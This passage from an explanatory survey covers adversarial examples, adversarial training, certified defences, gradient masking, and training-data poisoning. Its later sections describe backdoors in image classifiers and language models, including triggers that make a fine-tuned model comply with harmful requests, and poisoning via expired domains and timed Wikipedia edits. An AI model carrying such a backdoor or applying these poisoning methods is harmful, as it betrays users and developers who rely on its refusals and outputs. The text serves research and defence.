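Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for classes of this kind in general, the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance, the attacker's and the one implied by how the data vary. A change can be small by the attacker's measure but very large compared with the natural variation in the data.

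Whether real images contain such features is an empirical question. Ilyas and colleagues tested it with a relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They took each training image, say a dog, and made a small adversarial change so that the classifier labelled it as something else, say a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
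3. They gave the altered image the label "cat". After they had done this to the whole training set, nearly every label looked wrong to a human.
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels alone.
5. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They ran two versions. In one, they chose the new label at random for each image, so the visible content was almost useless for predicting the label. In the other, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so the visible content was misleading, and a classifier that had learned from it would label real dogs as cats. They repeated both versions on a simplified form of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

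| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The third row is the most striking, because the classifier could only have learned what real cats look like from the invisible changes to the dogs. These changes must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

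In a converse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a classifier trained to resist attacks and built new training images that kept mainly the features this classifier used. They started each new image from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until the classifier's last internal layer responded as it did to an original training image. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate and considerably more robust than usual. So the vulnerability depends partly on the data, not only on the network's design or the training algorithm.

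The theory would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar non-robust features, so a change that manipulates those features should fool many networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

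### Bugs as well as features

The online journal Distill published several replies in August 2019, along with answers from the original team. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the random-label version. An adversarial change can slightly strengthen an ordinary, robust feature, and a new classifier may learn from that faint signal. Goh calculated that this explained at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the fixed-label version to deal with this. There, robust features point towards the wrong answer, so leakage can't produce the 43.7% accuracy.

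Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the altered images weren't necessary. A network can learn to classify ordinary images from a training set of unaltered images that are all labeled incorrectly. Engstrom and colleagues thought this supported their view. They argued that when a mediocre classifier labels a horse in a green field as a frog, the wrong label still carries the information that frogs often appear against green backgrounds, and a new network can learn this.

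The most serious challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), in which Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer. These changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time but produced the same wrong label in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new classifier got only 2.5% of ordinary test images right. The standard attack gave 23.7% in the same setting, which suggests the size of the original effect depends a good deal on the details of the attack.

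Nakkiran also built a task with no subtle patterns to exploit. The images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and one training label in ten was wrong. A simple classifier could have tolerated changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. After a deep network had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so overfitting caused the vulnerability.

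Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that some do, and that fixing the bugs therefore won't make the problem go away. That seems right, and the two sides disagreed less than the titles suggest. Nakkiran's examples also strengthened the proposed link with transfer, since the changes a new network learned nothing from were also the ones that didn't transfer. The theory is weaker in its definition of a non-robust feature, which Nakkiran called vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the real data. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their experiments support a stronger claim than their definitions can express.

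It also remains unclear why people don't use these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, mentions two possible reasons, limited visual acuity and an inability to take in patterns spread across a whole image. It also asks whether the patterns are real aspects of the world or artifacts.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

If training for accuracy alone rewards fragile features, the obvious remedy is to change what training rewards. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 by mixing FGSM examples into the training of an MNIST network. The error rate on FGSM attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate under attack at 86% or more. But a network that resists a one-step attack like FGSM may still fail against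 one that searches more thoroughly.

Mądry and colleagues stated the goal without reference to any particular attack:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change $\delta$ in the permitted set $S$ that raises the loss most. The outer part is the developer's problem of finding weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the loss is close to zero at the true maximum, no permitted change fools the network.

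In practice nobody can compute the true maximum, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the bound and repeats a small FGSM step of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ keeps the image within the bound, as in the 2013 attack on PDF detectors. Training then alternates between attacking a batch of images and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on those attacked images.

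This could easily have failed, since a deep network's loss has many separate peaks and PGD may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It reached many different peaks, all about equally high. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, but admitted that isolated higher peaks could exist.

Robustness depended on both the strength of the attack used in training and the size of the network. For large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to resist FGSM but not PGD. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, even though they could learn the ordinary task. A robust boundary must lie some distance from every training image, which makes it more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

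The best CIFAR-10 network gave these results with a bound of 8 brightness levels out of 255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so training for robustness lowered accuracy on them by about eight percentage points. Accuracy on MNIST was much higher, at 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest one. Mądry and colleagues wrote that robust networks might be within reach, though they called the CIFAR-10 figures far from satisfactory.

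### Certified defences

The accuracy in the table falls as the attack gets stronger, and a better attack might lower it further. Robust accuracy measured by attacking a model is therefore only an upper limit on the true value. A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no change within a stated bound will alter the model's answer.

Szegedy and colleagues had already described one way to get such a proof. They calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change to its input. Small limits would guarantee that small changes have small effects, but AlexNet's eight limits multiply to about 790,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

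*Randomised smoothing* guarantees some robustness to small changes without analysing the network's layers. To classify an image, the defender makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the noisy copies still come from almost the same distribution as before, so the share of votes for each class can't change much, however erratic the network is. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses Gaussian noise, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalises the guarantee to other kinds of noise.

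For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, suppose the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half. In the worst case, the region where the network gives the winning answer has a flat edge and the attacker moves straight towards it. Working this case out shows that the answer can't change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of the votes, the certified radius is about 0.64. With 99% of the votes it is about 1.16.

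To obtain the proof, the defender has to run the network many times per image. These runs only estimate $p$, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty. More noise allows a larger radius but also makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee also depends on the norm. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing each of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, well outside both radii in the example. The certificate guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

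### Gradient masking and broken defences

Most proposed defences have come without a proof, only their inventors' reports of how well they held up under attack. Some of the reported figures were impossible. Mądry and colleagues noticed a paper that claimed 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so that no classifier can tell the classes apart. The paper had tested its defence only against FGSM, which failed to find this attack.

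A search can also fail because of gradient masking, which means the model lacks a useful gradient. This had briefly protected neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiments. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box security. They found that seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, a form of gradient masking, and showed that attackers can get around such defences.

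The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes several ways a defence can obfuscate gradients. It may include a step with no usable slope. For example, rounding every pixel to black or white makes the slope zero almost everywhere, which gives a gradient attack no direction to move in, although a small change can still flip a pixel close to the threshold. The attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient and keep it when testing the result. Other defences transform the image at random, so each gradient points in a different direction. Athalye and colleagues overcame these by averaging the gradient over many random draws. A defence may also feed the network's output back in repeatedly, which makes gradients vanish or explode as they would in an extremely deep network. Athalye and colleagues overcame this by rewriting the attacker's problem in terms of other variables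 whose gradients don't vanish or explode.

One warning sign is a black-box attack that succeeds where a white-box attack fails, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the white-box search must have gone wrong. Researchers made a checklist of five such signs and began to assume a defence was sound if it showed none of them. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that the signs don't cover every case, so passing the checklist is only weak evidence that a defence is sound.

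After 2018, researchers increasingly tested their defences with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being attacked. This was an improvement, but many researchers didn't attack their own defences hard enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the defences they examined from leading conferences, although the inventors of each had attempted an adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have worked against all of them. The result shows that a published adaptive evaluation was weak evidence of security, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field, because the thirteen defences illustrate a range of approaches and aren't a random sample.

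Researchers who test their own defence have an incentive to use a weak attack, because a stronger one makes their result look worse. A shared test removes some of that discretion. The public leaderboard RobustBench runs the same set of white-box and black-box attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracies than those reported in the original publications in almost all cases.

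Tramèr and colleagues say that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, which could make it hard to design a standard test. RobustBench partly addresses this by excluding the kinds of defence that most often mislead automatic attacks, such as those that use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each input. It also accepts results from tailored attacks and records the lowest accuracy that anyone has achieved against each defence.

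### How robust are image classifiers now?

The usual benchmark is still CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255, the setting in which Mądry and colleagues got 45.8% in 2017. The top model in a copy of the RobustBench table in *Initial Query*, a test question on Nicholas Carlini's website, dates from 2023 and classifies 93.27% of unaltered images correctly and 71.07% under attack. Later models may well have done better. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses the table's runner-up, at 70.69%, as its example of the state of the art.

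This is real progress, especially as AutoAttack is a harder test than the 20-step PGD attack of 2017. It has also taken a lot of data, as both top models trained on 50 million extra synthetic images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

Robust models lose less ordinary accuracy than they used to, though the size of the loss depends on the comparison. The leading model's 93.27% is about two points below what Mądry's network design achieved with ordinary training in 2017, but ordinary classifiers have also improved since then. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares each of 98 robust CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 with the ordinary accuracy of the same architecture and with the best ordinary classifiers.

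An attacker can make even the 2023 model misclassify nearly one in four of the images it normally classifies correctly, without changing any colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255.

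## How can an attacker act through the training data?

Unlike the attacks in the previous section, which changed only a trained network's input, poisoning changes the training data. An attacker can often do this without breaking into anything. For example, spam filters learn from mail that spammers send, and malware detectors learn from files that malware authors release. As *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out, an attacker can influence the training of any classifier whose operators retrain it on data collected during use.

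### How much false data can a learner tolerate?

Theorists worked on this question long before anyone poisoned a spam filter. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which they first presented in 1988, studied a learner that requests labelled examples of two classes. With probability $1-\beta$ it receives a genuine example, and with probability $\beta$ it receives whatever an adversary chooses. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state. The learner must, with high probability, find a classifier whose error rate on each class is below a target ε. (In this section ε is a target error rate, not a perturbation bound.) Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this unless

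$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For a target error of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. That is one example in 11.

The proof constructs two possible worlds that give the learner identical data. Suppose a spam filter has to find out whether newsletters are spam and invoices legitimate, or the other way round. In either world, the spam-like one makes up 10% of all spam and the other makes up 10% of legitimate mail. The adversary supplies one example in 11, so on average the filter receives:

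| The truth | 11 examples labelled "spam" | 11 examples labelled "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletters are spam, invoices legitimate | 9 stock tips, 1 newsletter, 1 false invoice | 9 personal emails, 1 invoice, 1 false newsletter |
| Invoices are spam, newsletters legitimate | 9 stock tips, 1 invoice, 1 false newsletter | 9 personal emails, 1 newsletter, 1 false invoice |

The training data doesn't show which examples are false, so the filter can't distinguish between the two rows. However it classifies newsletters and invoices, it will misclassify at least 10% of one class in at least one of the two worlds.

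Collecting more data only produces more of the same mixture. Learning can still require many examples when the adversary's share is below the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that if the share is $\Delta$ below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2$ examples, so halving $\Delta$ quadruples this number.

Random labeling mistakes do much less harm than false examples chosen by an adversary. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy when labels flip at random, as long as the flip rate stays clearly below one half. Random flips affect every kind of email equally, so most newsletters still carry the right label. The adversary in the table instead puts all the false examples where the filter has the least evidence.

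Kearns and Li also showed that when the set of possible rules is finite, a learner with enough data can succeed if the adversary controls less than ε/4 of the examples, or 2.5% for a target error of 10%. The learner does this by choosing a rule that disagrees with as few examples as possible, though finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

The limit applies to learners that must handle every possible distribution of data, and real data may be easier. It is also about average error on natural inputs. An attacker who wants the model to fail only on inputs that almost never occur naturally may need far less than 9% of the data, because those failures barely affect the average.

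### Poisoning a spam filter

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on its incoming mail, and that the attacker can choose the text of some emails, all of which the organisation correctly labels as spam.

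The correct labels are what makes the attack work. The attacker fills the emails with words from ordinary mail, so the filter learns that these words indicate spam and starts blocking legitimate messages. SpamBayes scores a word by how common it is in spam relative to legitimate mail:

$$P(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers that contain the word. Suppose there are 5,000 of each, and "meeting" appears in 100 legitimate emails and 5 spam emails. Its score is 0.05, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. After the filter trains on 101 attack emails containing the word, the score is 0.51, which is no evidence either way. (SpamBayes also smooths these scores, which matters mainly for rare words.)

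Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam. Each attack email contained either an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues note that the 1% figure understates the size of the attack because each email is so long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the original training set.

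The same study also tested a *focused attack*, which aims to block one particular message. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid could send spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. In a test on only 20 target messages, an attacker who used 300 attack emails against a 5,000-message inbox and guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification in 60% of cases.

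Their main defence was to train small filters with and without each new email, compare the filters' accuracy on 50 other messages, and discard the email if it lowered accuracy too much. This caught every dictionary attack email in a preliminary test and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because focused attacks target a message that hasn't arrived yet and may not visibly affect how the filter classifies the messages used for checking.

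### Choosing the worst training example

The dictionary attack required no search because SpamBayes scores each word separately. An attacker who wants to block legitimate mail can include as many words as possible in the attack emails. In most other learning algorithms, the effect of a new example depends on all the other examples, so the attacker has to work out what the model will learn from it.

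This gives a *two-level optimisation* problem, in which one optimisation contains another. Let $z$ be the example that the attacker adds to the training data $\mathcal{D}$ with the label $y$:

$$\max_z\; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(z)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(z)=\arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}\big(w;\ \mathcal{D}\cup\{(z,y)\}\big)$$

In the inner problem, ordinary training finds the weights $w^*$ that best fit the poisoned data. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisoned data so that those weights do badly on separate, clean examples. In adversarial training, the attacker instead solves the inner problem for fixed weights, and the developer solves the outer one.

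A simple classifier shows how the two levels interact. Suppose it gives each email a score and sets its spam threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes. Nine legitimate emails average 0 and the spam averages 10, so the threshold is 5. The attacker adds one email with a score of $z$ and gets it labelled as legitimate. The legitimate average becomes $z/10$, so retraining moves the threshold to $5+z/20$. With $z=40$ the threshold is 7, and a spam message with a score of 6 now gets through. The attacker needed to know that each unit of $z$ would move the threshold by 1/20, which is the slope of the inner problem's solution with respect to $z$.

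In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) showed how to calculate this slope for SVMs. An SVM's weights satisfy a set of equations at the optimum. If the attacker moves the added example slightly, the weights must shift so that these equations still hold, and the attacker can solve for the shift without retraining from scratch. The attack starts by copying an example from one class and giving the copy the other class's label. It then moves the copy a small step in the direction that most increases the loss on clean examples, updates the SVM, and repeats until the loss stops rising noticeably.

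They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, adding one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Most of the increase came from the search, since the mislabelled copy did much less damage before the attacker adjusted it. The adjusted image looked like a blurred mixture of the two digits.

The training set had only 100 images, and results varied a lot between runs. The attacker also knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic, though they suggest that an attacker could use a similar dataset instead. The experiment's main contribution was to show that attackers can optimise poisoned data, at least when the solution to the inner problem responds smoothly to changes in the data. For a deep network, the inner problem is an entire training run, and there are no similarly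 convenient equations for how its result changes with the data.

### Backdoors

Nelson's dictionary attack and Biggio's attack both make a model worse at its normal task, so a developer who checks its accuracy on clean data will probably notice. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attack that passes this check. The victim is a customer who pays a company to train a network or downloads one that is already trained. The customer tests the network on private images and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. The attacker therefore wants a network that works normally unless a chosen *trigger* appears in the input.

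Gu and colleagues built a backdoored digit classifier by copying some of the training images, adding a bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and giving the copies wrong labels. They then trained a standard network on the originals and copies together. That corner is always dark in the normal images, so the pixel reliably indicated the attacker's chosen label. They repeated this for all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error rate on normal images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell. When the pixel was present, the network gave the attacker's chosen label at least 99.91% of the time.

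A test set can't reveal this because accuracy is an average over the images in it. If a share $q$ of the test images contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

$$A=(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}}+q\,A_{\text{trigger}}$$

When no test images contain the trigger ($q = 0$), the measured accuracy $A$ is the same whether the network gets every triggered image right or every one wrong. Even if one test image in 10,000 happened to contain the trigger, failing on all such images would lower $A$ by only 0.01 percentage points. A larger test set drawn from the same source doesn't solve the problem. The tester would need to know the trigger or find a way to search for it.

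Changing the input usually has little effect unless the attacker has already changed the training data. Gu and colleagues showed this with a network that sorts US road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Adding a yellow square the size of a Post-it note reduced the accuracy of a network trained on clean data from 90.0% to 82.0%. A backdoored network was 86.4% accurate on normal signs but only 1.3% on signs with the square. In another version, they trained the network to label stop signs as speed limits only when the trigger was present, then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

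They also tested whether the backdoor would survive if a customer adapted the US network to Swedish signs by retraining the last three layers on clean data and keeping the earlier ones. The attacker could strengthen the backdoor beforehand by amplifying the inputs to neurons that responded only to the trigger.

| Original US network | Accuracy on normal Swedish signs | Accuracy with the trigger |
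|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The unamplified backdoor survived retraining, but it was much weaker. The customer left the layers containing the trigger-detecting neurons unchanged, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor would survive retraining of the whole network.

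An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the model's weakness and can pick a convenient trigger, whereas one who uses adversarial examples has to find a weakness that an honest developer didn't intend. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because networks are meant to recognise particular properties of an input and respond to them. AI safety researchers later planted backdoors to imitate hidden goals.

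The BadNets attacker is unusually powerful, however. They control the entire training process, and the smallest share of poisoned images that Gu and colleagues mention as successful in the digit experiments is 10%. Someone who can only put material on the internet has far less control.

### Poisoning data from the web

By 2023 there were hundreds of papers on what an attacker could do with access to training data, but few on how an attacker would get that access. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked at ten large image datasets whose publishers distribute lists of web addresses with captions or names, and each user downloads the images. The image at an address can change after the publisher has checked it, and an attacker can make this happen by buying a web domain that its owner has let expire. Carlini and colleagues call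 this *split-view poisoning*, because the publisher and the later user see different content.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports how much of ten datasets an attacker could have controlled in 2022 by buying expired domains. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. In LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. Earlier attacks had often needed only 0.01% of the data, but the comparison isn't exact because some of those attackers could also write the captions, while a domain buyer controls only the images.

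*Frontrunning poisoning* targets datasets built from periodic copies of a site such as Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time would rarely end up in the copy. But Wikipedia's copying process went through the articles in a predictable order, and an attacker could estimate to within a minute when it would reach a given article. An edit made just before that moment would stay in the dataset even after volunteers removed it from the site.

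Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of either type on a web-scale dataset. They alerted the publishers, who adopted a recommended check for six of the ten datasets. The publisher provides a digital fingerprint of each image, so that a user can discard any image that has changed. This also discards images that someone has harmlessly resized or cropped. For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order or waiting for moderators to correct the text. These measures protect data from changes after collection, but they don't help if a page was already malicious when the publisher first collected it.

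### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers had usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. Larger language models train on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach the same percentage, and attacks would seem to become harder as models grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether the percentage is the right measure.

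Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (learned weights). They trained half of the models on about 20 *tokens*, or pieces of words, per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on either half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of training data and number of poisoned documents.

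The backdoor was deliberately harmless. It made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a sequence of random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would have to choose between at each step. Gibberish has high perplexity, so they counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

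The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but no attack succeeded with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. An earlier experiment had poisoned 0.1% of the data. At that rate, the largest model's training set would contain roughly 155,000 poisoned documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution from the extra clean data. The trigger's rarity probably also helps the attacker, because adding ordinary text gives the model few examples of the correct response to it. This is compatible with Kearns and Li's theorem, which limits the average error on natural inputs but doesn't cover how many examples a learner needs to acquire behavior that natural inputs never trigger.

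Souly and colleagues checked the result with another behaviour by continuing to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it.

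The evidence therefore supports a constant number of poisoned documents only for two simple behaviours, over a roughly twentyfold range of model sizes. Nobody optimised the documents, so an attacker with better-designed ones might need fewer than 250, and a more complicated behaviour might require more.

### Do backdoors survive later training?

After this first stage, called *pretraining*, a company usually puts a language model through *post-training* before releasing it, to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without post-training, whereas testing whether a trigger overrides refusals often requires a model that has learned to refuse.

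They tested harmful behaviour separately by poisoning post-training. They *fine-tuned* Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Some examples taught it to refuse harmful requests, and the poisoned ones taught it to comply if a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service. The constant-number result therefore extends to a harmful behaviour, but here the attacker must be able to alter the fine-tuning data, which is usually harder than publishing a web page.

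*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms that small amounts of poison can be effective at this stage. Altering 2% of the examples that teach refusal made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that included the trigger, and almost none without it. The study also poisoned the next stage, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by swapping the two whenever the trigger appeared. An attacker may therefore have several opportunities to plant or reinforce the same backdoor.

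Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, and called earlier findings inconclusive. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarises previous work in which such backdoors survived at poisoning rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, roughly 60 to 600 times the lowest rate at which Souly's attack worked.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether backdoors survive post-training. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoors survived all three steps of post-training, which were imitating sample answers, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. This goes well beyond making a model produce gibberish, and it means that developers can't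 rely on clean post-training to remove a backdoor. However, the study set the amount of poison as a share of the training text, not as a fixed number of documents, so it doesn't by itself show that a few hundred documents would be enough in a much larger model.

Some researchers doubt that experiments like these can measure the danger to leading models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that poisoning has become harder to define, optimise and test since researchers moved from classifiers to language models. Success is easy to count when a backdoored classifier has to give a particular wrong label, but it has no exact definition when an attacker wants a language model to spread misinformation or produce harmful content. Developers also train models explicitly against such behaviour, and a later training stage can overwrite what an earlier one taught. Biggio's group could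 search for the most effective poison against SVMs, but nobody has a good way to do this for language models. A rigorous test requires training a poisoned model and a clean one for comparison, and a single training run of a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

The newer experiments address part of this. Gibberish and switches to German are easy to measure, and Souly's group was able to do enough training runs to compare model sizes. This is close to what Rando and colleagues recommend for scientific work, which is to study narrow, precisely defined problems. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both papers. The agent experiment shows that researchers can also track a backdoor through several training stages. Optimisation is still a problem, because the failure of an attack with one kind of document doesn't show that a better kind would fail. Experiments on 13-billion-parameter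 models also can't establish what would happen in the far larger systems that companies deploy.

Defenders against poisoning have one advantage over defenders against evasion attacks. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. But the developer has to recognise what the attacker planted, which may not be visible in the documents. Souly and colleagues describe work by Wassim Bouaziz and others in which a model learned a chosen response to a secret prompt even though neither the prompt nor the response appeared in its training text.

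## What counts as an adversarial input?

Researchers use "adversarial example" both for a spammer's stock tip padded with extra words to get past a filter and for photographs altered so that AlexNet labelled them as ostriches. Goodfellow coined the term while co-writing Szegedy's paper, and in 2018 he said the field had no accepted definition of it.

The definitions in use differ on four questions:

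1. Must someone intend the failure?
2. Must the input be a changed version of some starting input, and if so, how small must the change be?
3. By what standard is the model's output wrong?
4. Must the attack succeed?

Szegedy and colleagues used the term "adversarial example" for a natural image that had been altered too slightly for people to notice and that a network then misclassified. Goodfellow came to prefer a much broader definition from a 2017 blog post he co-wrote, which covers any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". He emphasised that the input need not be a slightly altered version of another one, that a mistake is a departure from correct behaviour rather than from what people perceive, and that an input still counts if the attack fails.

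*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a framework for comparing what attackers know about their targets, also requires that someone crafted the input as an attack, but the attack has to work. An input that the model handles correctly is therefore not an adversarial example. The paper calls an example *grounded* if the attacker made it from an ordinary input, and it sets no limit on the size of the change.

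These definitions all concern inputs to a trained model, so they exclude poisoned training data. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, treat "adversarial example" and "evasion attack" as equivalent. They note that a spammer in the older literature might alter every character of an email, while researchers on adversarial examples would allow perhaps a few changes. They consider this difference irrelevant to security because a machine can't tell a small change from a large one.

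### Intention and success

Goodfellow's own example is a photo he took on his phone of an apple in a mesh bag. A state-of-the-art vision model tagged it only as "material". His family could tell that the bag held fruit, and apple was their best guess. When he blurred the photo, the model labelled it as still life photography, so it could process this kind of image, but the bag had interfered too much.

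He uses the photograph twice in his lecture, first to show that models fail on natural but unusual pictures like those people take with their phones. He later presents it as an adversarial example, because he had deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. If a shopper had taken the same picture, the wrong tag would have been an ordinary mistake. So if an adversarial input requires intent, nobody can tell from the input alone whether it is adversarial.

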